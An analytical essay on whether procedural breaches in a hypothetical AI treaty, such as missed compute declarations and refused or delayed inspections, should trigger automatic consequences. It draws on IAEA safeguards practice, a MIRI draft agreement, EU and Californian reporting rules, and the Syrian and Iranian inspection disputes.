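# Missed declarations, refused inspections and broken seals as automatic triggers in an AI treaty

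## What counts as a procedural breach, and why it seems easy to enforce

Suppose an AI treaty requires each party to send the treaty's secretariat a list of its large data centres by 31 March every year, and bans training runs (the long computations that produce AI models) above a certain size. On 1 April, one party's list has not arrived. Anyone with access to the secretariat's inbox can confirm this in a minute. That same week, another government faces an accusation that a company on its territory trained a model over the limit. It replies that there were two runs, each under the limit, and that the second only refined the product of the first. Settling this could easily take longer than the training did, because inspectors need the company's logs, a way to verify them, and a rule for when two runs count as one.

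The missing list is a *procedural breach*, a failure in a duty that makes checking possible, such as declaring sites and activities, admitting inspectors, or leaving seals and monitoring equipment intact. The oversized run, if it happened, is a *substantive breach*, a violation of the limit or ban itself. In nuclear arms control, failing to submit an inventory report would be a procedural breach, and using plutonium in a bomb would be a substantive one. Declarations exist so that outsiders can check the limit, and a state can fail to send one without having come close to the limit.

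A drafter who wants the treaty to have some force may attach an *automatic trigger* to the procedural duties, so that a defined event brings a defined consequence without a new political decision. Any such clause raises the question of whether a procedural breach can substitute for proof of a substantive one.

### The case for procedural triggers

Procedural breaches seem easy to enforce largely because they are easy to prove. A declaration is due on a fixed date, so the parties cannot dispute when the breach occurred. The people who have to report a breach also observe it directly, since the secretariat can see that a declaration is missing and inspectors know when guards turn them away. Compliance is also within a government's power. It may be unable to guarantee that no company on its territory ever exceeds a training limit, but it can submit a declaration and order a site to admit inspectors.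 Finally, nobody has to prove intent. A government accused of a forbidden training run can reply that somebody miscounted or that an employee acted alone, whereas a clause on late declarations can disregard motive altogether.

Another argument, based on incentives, is probably stronger. In *Defining Noncompliance* (2009), John Carlson, then head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, thought it unrealistic to expect inspectors to catch a state with weapon components. A state close to exposure would more likely deny them access to the site and then dispute whether poor cooperation amounts to a violation. A guilty state will refuse entry if the consequences are milder than those of discovery. A procedural trigger attaches consequences to the refusal itself, whatever the inspectors would have found.

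Automatic consequences would also take the decision away from governments that would rather not make it. Carlson quotes President Barack Obama, who in Prague that April called for "immediate consequences for countries caught breaking the rules". Governments have not always wanted such consequences, and Carlson blames a three-year delay in the formal finding against Iran partly on worry about what it would set off.

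Automatic triggers work best for obvious breaches, such as an annual list that never arrives. The secretariat can miss a single data centre left out of a list that arrives on time, because the file looks complete. A party's control is also less certain when a private company owns the building. And a clause that ignores motive will sometimes be triggered by a *false alarm*, where a party has committed no substantive breach but an official has, for example, missed a deadline.

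### What "automatic" can mean

People use "automatic" for three different acts: recording a breach, finding it to be a violation, and imposing the consequence. A drafter has to decide separately whether each should be automatic.

For the missing list, recording means entering in a register on 1 April that the party has filed nothing, which software could do for the secretariat. Finding a violation is a legal judgement on that recorded fact, and the fact may not settle it. The party may have had an extension, the secretariat's own system may have rejected the file, or the party may no longer have a data centre large enough to list and have thought it owed no report. Imposing the consequence means taking something from the party, such as a vote or a shipment of chips.

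A treaty can automate one of these acts and leave the rest to people. The secretariat might automatically publish every missed date, with any further step requiring a vote of the parties. Or the text might deem any list more than 30 days late a violation but let governments choose the penalty. A treaty could also skip the finding and pause chip exports to the party on the thirtieth day until the list arrives, without anyone ruling that the party had committed a violation. An objection to one of these designs may not apply to another, so arguments about "automatic enforcement" in general tend to be unproductive.

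### How the IAEA divides the work

The best-known body that polices such duties is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Each signs a *safeguards agreement*, which lets the IAEA check its nuclear material and facilities. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Its inspectors compare what they find on site with what the state has reported. If they conclude that the state is not complying, they tell the Director General, who heads the agency and must pass their report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board can then make a *non-compliance finding*, a formal decision that the state has broken its safeguards agreement. If it does, it calls on the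 state to fix the breach and reports the case to the United Nations Security Council, which can order sanctions.

Recording is the only one of the three acts that the IAEA does routinely. Twice a year, it sends each state with a standard NPT agreement a statement of any delays in the state's reports (IAEA, *Safeguards Glossary*, 2022). It issues separate statements for inventory changes, material balances and physical inventories. The IAEA can therefore have a record of a state's late reports without anyone having found the state in violation.

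The IAEA's inspectors, and then its Board, must find that a state has violated its obligations. The consequences are mostly optional. If the state fails to correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off technical assistance or ask for the return of supplied material, and the agency may suspend the state's membership privileges. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, sets out these powers in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a study for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. He describes the report to the Security Council as the main sanction. Under the agency's founding Statute the Board "shall" report non-compliance, but under the model safeguards agreement it "may" report when the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. Heinonen takes this to mean that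 the Board can in practice choose whether to report.

That second route matters for drafting a trigger because it rests on an *inability to verify*. Without having to decide whether a substantive breach occurred, the Board can find that inspectors cannot confirm compliance. Carlson, an experienced safeguards official, suggests reading the two provisions together, so that the Statute's procedure would cover unambiguous cases and the model agreement's wording would also reach less clear ones. He counts as unambiguous both detected diversion, which is the substantive breach, and a refusal to allow inspections, which is a procedural one.

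Carlson opposed making the process mechanical. If the IAEA Statute's phrase about compliance with all the conditions of an agreement were read literally, every lapse would count as non-compliance. He objected that safeguards cases would then fill the agendas of the Board and the Security Council, and that cases with no bearing on international peace would weaken the term. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, disagreed. He favoured a stricter rule and feared that politics would sway the Board. Carlson shared that fear but preferred to address it with guidelines.

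Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, is more doubtful even about guidelines. Findlay writes that the non-compliance process "cannot be rendered machine-like and automatic", and that careful definitions will be hard to apply in the marginal cases that need them. Findlay also approves of the agency staff's decision in 2003 that they no longer had to use the word "non-compliance" in their reports, which leaves the Board, made up of governments, to take responsibility for the accusation.

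Carlson and Findlay know the system well, and their objections are serious. But the objections apply to automatic findings, in a system where a finding can lead to a state's referral to the Security Council. They don't apply to automatic recording, which the IAEA already does. They also don't clearly apply to a small, reversible consequence that follows a missed date and implies no verdict, so a drafter could accept them all and still include such a clause.

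### Anomalies and violations in the IAEA's glossary

The agency's vocabulary has a term for events that worry inspectors before anybody has called them violations. An *anomaly*, as the IAEA now defines it, is an unusual observable condition that might result from diversion or misuse, or some other issue that frustrates or restricts the agency's ability to reach a conclusion about a state. The 2022 glossary gives eight examples of possible anomalies and adds that there may be others:

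- denial or restriction of access to information or places that the IAEA has a right to see
- unreported changes to a facility's design or operation that matter for safeguards
- a significant inventory difference, when the operator's accounts and the material on site do not match
- a significant departure from the agreed system of records and reports
- an operator's failure to follow agreed measurement standards or sampling methods
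- evidence of tampering with the agency's equipment, including its seals and cameras
- a question or inconsistency that follow-up work has not resolved
- inability to attain a safeguards objective in the state, "regardless of the reason"

Five of the eight are procedural breaches or close to it. The last requires no fault, so a war that kept inspectors from travelling could qualify. In each example, there is something the inspectors don't know.

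The current edition's entry for *non-compliance* is a single sentence that defines it as a violation by a state of its obligations under its safeguards agreement, with no examples. The IAEA did give examples in the previous edition, from 2001, and several of them closely matched entries on its list of anomalies.

| Event | Possible anomaly, 2001 | Possible anomaly, 2022 | Example of non-compliance, 2001 |
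|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Significant departure from the agreed records and reports | Same | Violation of the agreed recording and reporting system |
| Access | Denial or restriction of inspectors' access for inspection | Denial or restriction of access to information or locations | Obstruction of inspectors; preventing the IAEA from verifying |
| Seals and equipment | Seals lost, tampered with or detached by outsiders; tampering with other equipment | Evidence of tampering with equipment, with no separate entry for lost seals | Interference with the operation of safeguards equipment |

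Under the 2001 glossary, a locked gate could be a problem for the inspectors to resolve or a violation of the agreement. The glossary had no rule for telling which, so the decision took judgement, and it still does. The staff assess each issue by its effect on their ability to reach a conclusion about the state. The state gets a chance to explain before the matter goes further, whether the problem is an anomaly or a lesser inconsistency in the records, as Heinonen notes in the UNIDIR study. Even classifying something as an anomaly can require judgement, because a departure from the reporting system has to be "significant", and an inventory report that arrives four days late presumably is not.

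The deletion of the examples in 2022 did not change anyone's obligations, because the glossary has no legal status, as its foreword makes clear. The foreword gives no reason for the deletion. If anything, the bare definition is wider than the old list, since a report one day late is, on a literal reading, a violation of an obligation. Yet the agency covers late reports in its half-yearly statement and does not take each one to the Board. Even the best-known inspectorate, then, does not treat every procedural breach as a violation that requires governments to respond. A drafter who copied the anomaly list into a trigger clause would be attaching penalties to events that were listed only as reasons to investigate.

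The IAEA still has good reason to investigate procedural breaches. Its glossary also lists tampering with seals and cameras, falsifying reports and obstructing inspectors as "concealment methods", the steps a state might take to hide a diversion. But a broken seal alone doesn't show that a state is guilty, because seals can break in innocent states too.

### International commitments on AI in December 2026

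No AI treaty with declarations and inspections is in force, although researchers have published drafts. What exists between governments is much thinner.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and open a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to report. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), was no more specific. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI,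 according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has published terms for the guardrails, and without terms neither has a duty to make declarations that it could then miss.

The Dutch government has published the text of the Paris Call for AI safety and security, of 9 November 2026, as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories include France, Japan and the United Kingdom, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but neither the United States nor China. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories also recognise the value of sharing timely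 information on serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help with them.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks teeth. The complaint is fair, since the document has no penalties or inspections, but penalties alone would not fix it. The promise to publish evaluation findings has no deadline, so if a signatory had published nothing by next November, nobody could name the day on which it broke its promise. A company that turned away an outside evaluator could say that evaluation was not appropriate in that case, and the text would support it.

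## Declarations that are late, missing, incomplete or false

The Paris Call sets no deadline for signatories to publish what they promised. A treaty with procedural triggers would need several such deadlines, and one published draft shows what they might be. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the articles of an agreement that the United States and China would lead, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop AI development before it produces systems that far surpass people. Drafters who don't share that aim can still borrow from the text, since any agreement that caps training would need similar declarations.

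### What the draft would have parties declare

The draft measures training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. It bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, or above 10²³ if they further train an existing model. Any run above 10²² must be reported in advance and approved in writing by American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs need neither a report nor approval. These limits are low enough that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024 and trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, would have been illegal.

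Parties must also register every chip cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares that to the equipment of a well-funded university lab, so a party's register would have to include universities and mid-sized companies as well as the big data centres.

| What a party declares | What creates the duty | Deadline |
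|---|---|---|
| A register of chip clusters, giving the location, type, quantity and interconnects of the chips, with serial numbers "where available" | Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | 120 days after the agreement takes effect, then an update at least every 90 days |
| A transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad | A planned transfer | 14 days before; in an emergency, as soon as practicable |
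| A training run, with all its code and data and an estimate of its total operations | A run above 10²² operations | Before the run starts |
| A small change to an approved run | A change from a list agreed in advance | When the party makes it |
| A run above the thresholds that the party discovers | The discovery | None given, but the party must halt the run |

All of this goes to the Coalition Technical Body, which serves as the agreement's secretariat.

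Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and leave much of the detail to annexes that negotiators would have to write. These would define an AI chip precisely, list the relevant chipmaking equipment, identify which factories count as chip producers, and explain how the secretariat monitors a reported run and certifies the destruction of old chips. For declarations, the definition of a chip matters most. The provisional one covers processors designed mainly for AI and says that it "may also include" other hardware that owners could repurpose. A party could leave a hall full of gaming processors off its register and argue that it had no duty to declare them. The accompanying commentary, which is not part of the treaty text, would count any chips that someone could set up for AI work.

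The articles that create these duties set no automatic penalty for a missed deadline. A party with a complaint notifies the other party, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If that fails, the complaint goes to an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either could probably block a finding against itself. Under the draft, anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, but only once someone has shown that the training run took place.

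### What a checker has to know

The secretariat can establish that a register is late from the date alone, but the wording of the deadline could be tighter. An update "no later than every 90 days" might mean 90 days from the last due date or 90 days from the last filing. If it means the last filing, a party that files ten days early brings its next deadline forward by ten days.

Other deadlines depend on when the party does something. Suppose a party reports a training run on 3 June. The report is on time if the run started on 4 June and late if it started on 1 June, but the secretariat knows only when the report arrived. Inspectors stationed at a declared site could supply the start date, but nobody could do so for an undeclared site. Similarly, the secretariat can't tell whether a party gave 14 days' notice of a chip transfer without knowing when the chips left. A company may also plan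 a run of 8 × 10²¹ operations, which needs no report, and then extend it past the 10²² reporting threshold. The report was due before the run began, so the company can no longer file on time.

Missing declarations are harder to judge, because a party is in breach only if it owed a declaration. Three servers with eight H100s each count as a cluster if they are in the same building. If they are in three different cities with slow connections between them, they count only if their owner has networked them to work together. A checker then has to know how the owner uses the servers to prove that the party should have registered them. A party can also owe a report on a training run that used chips it never had to declare. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, a cluster just below the registration threshold, could reach 10²² operations in about a week.

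Software can reject a register with an empty quantity column, but it can't tell when a whole data centre is missing. To notice that, the secretariat needs its own information about which data centres exist, and it will have less of this for smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100, although the duty to register starts just above 16.

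A cluster in the uncertain range could be large enough to complete a forbidden run within weeks. On the paper's assumptions about chip speed, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations. At the same rate per chip, 1,000 would need about 12 days. A party could leave a 1,000-chip cluster off one quarterly register and finish the run weeks before the next register was due.

Checkers can learn some of what they need by comparing declarations. States with a standard safeguards agreement report their stocks of nuclear material and every movement of it between accounting areas, so the reported movements should account for any change in stocks. *Advanced Algorithms for Scrutiny of Mandatory State Reports Declarations to the IAEA* describes Los Alamos National Laboratory's work on software that looks for irregularities in these reports. Serial numbers would allow similar checks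 on chips, since a chip that a seller reports as shipped should appear in the buyer's register. These checks work best when the two records come from different governments, because a government that controls both can leave the same chips out of each.

Omissions can also be innocent. Australia was the first country to apply the IAEA's additional protocol, a supplementary agreement under which a state declares more and gives inspectors wider access. According to Findlay, inspectors told the Australians that they need not declare certain material. When later inspectors found it, the agency considered listing it as an anomaly until Australia protested. Uzbekistan had no such excuse in 2013, when it failed to declare small amounts of nuclear material and some small-scale activities. The IAEA still saw no proliferation concern, and it had settled most of the issues with Uzbekistan by the following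 year.

For a false declaration, a checker needs the same independent knowledge of the facts. If the clause punishes lying and not just error, the checker must also find out what the government knew, which may be very little. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) counts 20 states with at least one nuclear facility whose national authorities had limited ability to check what operators told them. It also describes poor measurement or accounting in 21 accounting areas, where the agency found discrepancies in the books but no sign of diversion. A government that forwards a company's chip count could be wrong for similar reasons, without lying. The estimate of a run's total operations could also be wrong because it is a forecast.

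The AI draft offers one way to catch false statements about what chips have been doing. The secretariat could have a declared computation rerun and check whether the result matches. This would test the work a party had declared, but it couldn't uncover work the party had left out.

Of the four failures, only lateness can be established mechanically, and only where the treaty sets a date that doesn't depend on anything the party does. A government with a secret cluster has good reason to submit a complete-looking register on time, in which case a trigger based on lateness would not apply.

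### How often states file late at the IAEA

Such a trigger would, however, affect many other states. Findlay gives the IAEA's figures for 2013, when roughly 120 states had an additional protocol in force. That year 55 states sent a total of 503 declarations late. Another 1,202 declarations from 48 states had never arrived, but that total covers all the years since each state's protocol took effect. Nineteen states had not yet sent their first declaration.

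Late reporting was common in some unexpected countries. New Zealand filed 87% of its reports late and Denmark 42%, while Serbia, Namibia and Venezuela filed all of theirs late. Japan had one of the largest reporting burdens but filed less than 1% of its 30,390 reports late.

These figures make it hard to choose a threshold. If each late report counted as a breach, Japan could have committed up to 303 breaches despite being far more punctual than New Zealand. A rule based on the share of late reports would be fairer to Japan but harshest on countries with very little to report. Findlay points out that Jamaica filing all its protocol reports late matters much less for proliferation than Denmark filing 42% late, because Denmark is responsible for Greenland and its uranium.

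In 2019 the IAEA received protocol declarations from 113 states, about 80% of those with a protocol in force. Twenty-three sent nothing, and 16 of these had never sent a first declaration. Another 18 filed significantly late, a recurring problem for ten of them. In each of the seven years up to 2019, more than 30% of the states with a protocol had some difficulty of this kind. The 2019 figures can be compared only roughly with those for 2013, because the agency counted states in 2019 rather than individual late declarations, but there is no sign in them that the problem had ended.

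In 2019, an automatic penalty for missing or significantly late declarations would have applied to about 41 states, nearly a third of those with a protocol. The IAEA reviewed its difficulties with reporting and access that year and found nothing that raised a proliferation concern, so as far as the agency could tell, all 41 penalties would have been false alarms. That finding was not conclusive, because the agency was still working out whether 62 states with a protocol had undeclared material or activities.

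Whether that is a problem depends on what the penalty is for. Some environmental treaties penalise missing reports simply for being missing, so the penalty need not imply an accusation. A trigger that treats lateness as a sign of cheating is much harder to defend. The more often innocent parties file late, the less suspicion a late report should raise, and innocent parties routinely file late with the IAEA.

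A drafter could reduce false alarms by limiting the trigger to parties with something substantial to declare. Of the 23 states that sent nothing in 2019, 21 had a small quantities protocol, a simplified arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear activity. Of the 18 with significant delays, only five had a nuclear facility under safeguards. If the rule had applied only to states with facilities, about seven at most would have triggered it. Findlay objects to exempting small states because equal treatment is a founding principle of safeguards and developing countries insist on it. The objection is weaker against a threshold that applies to everyone. A rule for any party with more than, say, 10,000 registered H100-equivalents would cover a small rich country and exempt a large poor one. It would also exempt a party that had failed to register its chips, so it can only enforce punctual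 reporting.

The reasons for late filing also matter. In 2019, a quarter of the states with small quantities protocols had no contact person who answered the IAEA's messages, and some states had no safeguards authority at all. The agency identified 19 states that still owed a first report of some kind and drew up a plan to help each one. By the time of the agency's own report, one of these states had sent its first protocol declarations and another had sent its first inventory.

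Publicity seems to have worked faster on a different group. A restricted IAEA report for 2012 named eight states with especially poor records, and somebody leaked it to the press. During 2013 five of the eight (Greece, Ireland, Mexico, Portugal and Uruguay) cleared their entire backlogs of 14 to 17 reports each. Findlay credits the naming and shaming. Five countries are too few to prove that, but a government that can clear its backlog within a year probably had the means to file all along. Publishing the missed date may be enough of a consequence for such a party. A party without a working office first needs help setting one up, which a penalty would not provide.

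### Reporting duties in EU and Californian law

Legislators have already made some of these choices for companies. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations of training. The developer has two weeks from the day the model meets that condition, or from the day the developer learns that it will. This wording covers a training run that grows larger than planned, because the two weeks can start partway through training.

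The Act also deals sensibly with missing notifications. If the Commission learns of an undeclared model by another route, it can designate the model without a notification, and the stricter duties for such models then apply. A developer that doesn't notify the Commission may therefore delay those duties but can't avoid them permanently.

A late notification does not automatically lead to a fine, because the Commission must first find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It can then fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act's rules on these models or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request.

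California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It does not require them to announce training runs. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office.

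For these large developers, a missing report or a materially false statement about catastrophic risk can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case. The law excuses false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so someone must again look into the developer's state of mind. The 15-day limit has the same weakness as the treaty draft's rule on training runs, because it starts on a day that only the developer may know.

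SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. By December, neither had been in place long enough for enforcement practice to settle. The EU and California have far more power over companies than a treaty secretariat would have over states, yet their laws still require an official to decide that a late or false report deserves a penalty. Governments will probably want at least that protection for themselves, unless the automatic consequence is small.

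### Drafting a duty that a trigger can use

A drafter can word the treaty so that many failures can be identified by checking a calendar, without an investigation. The simplest step is to replace the rolling 90-day period with fixed dates, such as 1 March, 1 June, 1 September and 1 December. Every party then files on the same day, and nobody can argue about when the period began. Notices of transfers and training runs can't have fixed dates, so they should stay outside the automatic trigger, even though they may matter more than the scheduled declarations.

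Parties with no clusters should also have to file a *nil return*, a signed statement that they have nothing to report. Silence is then a breach for any party, and the secretariat doesn't have to prove that the party owed a register. If a hidden cluster is later discovered, the government can't say that it misunderstood the duty, because it has signed a false statement. But nil returns also create new late filers, mostly among small states like those that fail to report to the IAEA. The form should therefore take only a few minutes to complete, and a party without chips might file it once a year instead of four times.

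Each filing should produce a dated receipt. Without one, a party can claim that it sent the register and the secretariat lost it, and sometimes the claim will be true. The receipt should confirm that the file opened and list any blanks, and the secretariat should extend the deadline if its own system is down. Receipts would matter more if a lack of response had legal effects. An earlier version of the MIRI draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, let a party treat 30 days without a response to its training report as approval, unless the agency had asked for more time. Under that rule, a government would need proof of the day the agency received its report. The November 2025 text drops the rule and requires written approval.

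The treaty should also list the fields that a register must contain, so that software can check whether a form is complete. If a serial number is required only "where available", a blank could mean that the chip has none or that nobody looked. It would be better to require either the number or a stated reason for its absence. A complete form can still be false, so the receipt should state that the secretariat has accepted the format without confirming the facts. A party should be able to ask for a written ruling on doubtful items, such as the gaming processors, and rely on it afterwards, which would have helped Australia.

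Finally, parties need a safe way to admit mistakes. If correcting a register brings the same penalty as a discovered omission, an official who finds a forgotten cluster has good reason not to report it. The treaty could waive the penalty for any error that a party corrects on its own initiative. A cheating party could exploit this by keeping a cluster off the register until inspectors announced a visit and then "correcting" the omission. So the waiver should end once the secretariat has asked about the site or given notice of an inspection. It should also cover only the faulty declaration, so that a party that registers a cluster late would still have to answer for any forbidden run it had carried out there.

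## Inspectors refused or delayed

Once the secretariat has announced an inspection, the party must let the inspectors in. A refusal is often harder to prove than a missing list, because governments that keep inspectors out seldom refuse outright. They ask for another date, spend weeks considering the request, or let inspectors into the site but not into the one useful room.

### From the notice to the server room

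A state can obstruct an inspection before it is announced by rejecting inspectors or withholding their visas. The IAEA may send only inspectors whom the state has accepted by name, and a state can withdraw its acceptance. Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors and had not reversed this by June 2024, according to UN News' *Iran's uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access* (2024). A state is entitled to object to an individual, so one rejection does not amount to refusing an inspection, but enough rejections can leave the agency without people who know the plant. Withheld visas have the same effect, and a consulate can say that it is still processing the application. An AI treaty would be more vulnerable to these tactics, because few people can audit a large training cluster and many of them have worked for a company that some party distrusts. Parties could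 approve a list of inspectors each January and issue visas for the whole year, which would settle both issues before any particular inspection.

Inspectors then give notice of the site and time. Under the IAEA's additional protocol, they normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site for another visit. A party might claim that the notice never arrived or that it named the wrong building. A dated receipt shows that the notice arrived, and quoting the site's number from the party's own register identifies the building.

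A state can hide delay most easily in its reply to an inspection request. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that on 2 February 2026 Iran answered a request to visit two sites by writing that it was "currently under consideration". Inspectors got into both sites on 14 and 15 February. When the letter arrived, its wording didn't make clear whether Iran would grant access, so a trigger can't depend on the wording of a reply and needs a deadline for access instead.

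After a government agrees to an inspection, inspectors still need a flight, permission to land and an escort to the gate, and the government controls most of these. It can also obstruct them once they arrive. In June 2008, IAEA inspectors visited Dair Alzour in Syria, where Israel had bombed a building the year before. The United States believed that the building had been a nuclear reactor. Findlay recounts that Syria gave the inspectors unrestricted access to every building on the site. By then it had razed the bombed building and put up another in its place. It would not show them the debris, or any documents to support its claim that the bombed building had been for making missiles. A trigger that applied only when inspectors were turned away at the gate would not have covered this.

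### Syria's research reactor, 2009–10

Syria's clearest refusal concerned a different site, a small research reactor in Damascus that it had declared to the IAEA. Inspectors had unexpectedly found particles of chemically processed uranium there in samples from 2008. In November 2009 Syria offered an explanation involving uranium concentrate and another uranium compound that it had never declared, and the agency wanted samples of both. Syria admitted inspectors on 17 November and let them interview one of the people who had done the experiments, but it did not satisfy their requests for further clarification. By February 2010 it was refusing the agency's request to inspect the reactor. One reason it gave, which Findlay calls implausible, was that key staff were busy supporting Syria's delegation at IAEA Board meetings.

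A leaked American cable describes a briefing that the agency's staff gave to members of the Board on 24 February. Somebody asked whether it was unusual for a state to refuse an inspection at a declared site, and whether this was a violation. Olli Heinonen, then head of safeguards, answered that inspections often move by a day or two for technical reasons, but that the state normally offers another date well in advance. The legal adviser, Johan Rautenbach, said that a flat refusal would not be consistent with Syria's obligations, but quickly added that he understood the two sides were discussing a new date. Diplomats in the room thought they heard him start to say "violation" and stop. The Syrian ambassador and the head of Syria's atomic energy commission sat at the back and did not speak.

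Heinonen, frustrated, told the Americans privately that Syria had handed the agency "a golden ticket" and that he would have called the refusal non-compliance. The two men seem to have agreed about the law but disagreed about whether a state that is still discussing dates has refused, and the agreement set no deadline they could use to decide. Heinonen's remark at the briefing suggests a better test than Rautenbach's, based on whether a postponement comes with a new date.

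Politics also affected how far the agency would go. Heinonen said he would want to see strong government support for this routine inspection before he believed governments would back a *special inspection*, which the IAEA requests when routine information is not enough. A British adviser warned the Director General, Yukiya Amano, against taking on too many difficult cases at once, since he already had Iran to deal with.

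In September 2010 Syria agreed to a plan of action, and in April 2011 it let inspectors visit the plant at Homs that had processed the uranium concentrate. The agency reported in May that Syria's explanations were "not inconsistent" with its findings and returned the matter to routine inspection. In the same report, it concluded that the bombed building at Dair Alzour was very likely a reactor. A trigger based on refusals would have caught Syria only for the lesser offence, because the plain refusal concerned a fairly small matter and the far more serious violation was at the site where Syria had let inspectors in.

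### Iran since June 2025

Inspections in Iran stopped before the government refused them. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and had decided by the end of the month to withdraw its staff for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The agency replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

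Access then returned in part. Inspectors went back to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in late August, and on 9 September, in Cairo, Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures covering all of Iran's declared sites. Access still had to go through Iran's internal procedures, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*. Iran declared the agreement terminated on 20 November, the day the Board adopted a resolution demanding more information. Even so, by late February 2026 inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 declared facilities that the strikes had missed, though none of the bombed ones. The remaining undamaged facility was a building site with no nuclear material.

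On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its work there a second time. Since then it has inspected only Bushehr, in early June and mid-September. In its June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency could not give information on the current size or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. Before the first attacks Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month.

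Vice President JD Vance announced on 22 June that Iran would let inspectors return. ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* (2026) reported that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, expected visits to enrichment sites under an interim deal with Washington. Iran's foreign ministry denied any such plan on 23 June, according to Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* explained Tehran's position that key sites would stay closed until a final deal. No final deal followed, and in September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council.

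Iran's case is better than its critics usually allow. Iran's *Key Arguments and Counterarguments Concerning the U.S.-E3 Proposed Draft Resolution* (2026), a government paper from June, points out that the IAEA suspended the inspections, which is true of both occasions. It adds that no standard procedures exist for inspecting nuclear sites after an attack. Iran had also warned that further strikes were likely, and Western governments had treated the warning as a pretext. On 3 February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that it could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of "perceived threats", and the bombing resumed 25 days later.

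The legality of the attacks was also doubtful at best. On the first day, Grossi reminded the Board that the agency's member states had declared in resolutions that an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates the UN Charter.

But none of this fully justifies Iran's refusal. International law can excuse a state when an outside force makes a duty materially impossible to perform, and Iran used similar language in its letters, calling normal safeguards "materially impracticable". Iran could still have met some of the IAEA's requests. The agency wanted a written report on the bombed sites and their uranium, which requires no visit. It also wanted to examine the design of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and offered to meet in an office in Tehran to do so. Iran had declared the plant the day before the first attack, and the agency still doesn't know its exact location. Iran also can't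 easily present its refusal as retaliation, because it owes access to the IAEA, which didn't attack it.

The complaint about missing procedures is weaker still. Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, said that the IAEA could not claim a right to inspect attacked sites until there were approved rules for doing so, NEI Magazine reported in September. The Cairo agreement had contained such procedures, but Iran ended it. Eslami also said that inspections were continuing normally at sites that had not been hit, but since February the IAEA had visited only Bushehr and had not visited ten other undamaged facilities.

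Western governments answer that nothing prevents the inspectors from returning. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a statement by France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States published by the UK government, cites the agency's view that there is "no current technical or nuclear safety reason" to stay away. The four governments repeated the point in November. The claim covers dangers such as radiation and damaged buildings. It does not cover the risk of another air strike like those one of the four governments had already carried out, so both sides could be right.

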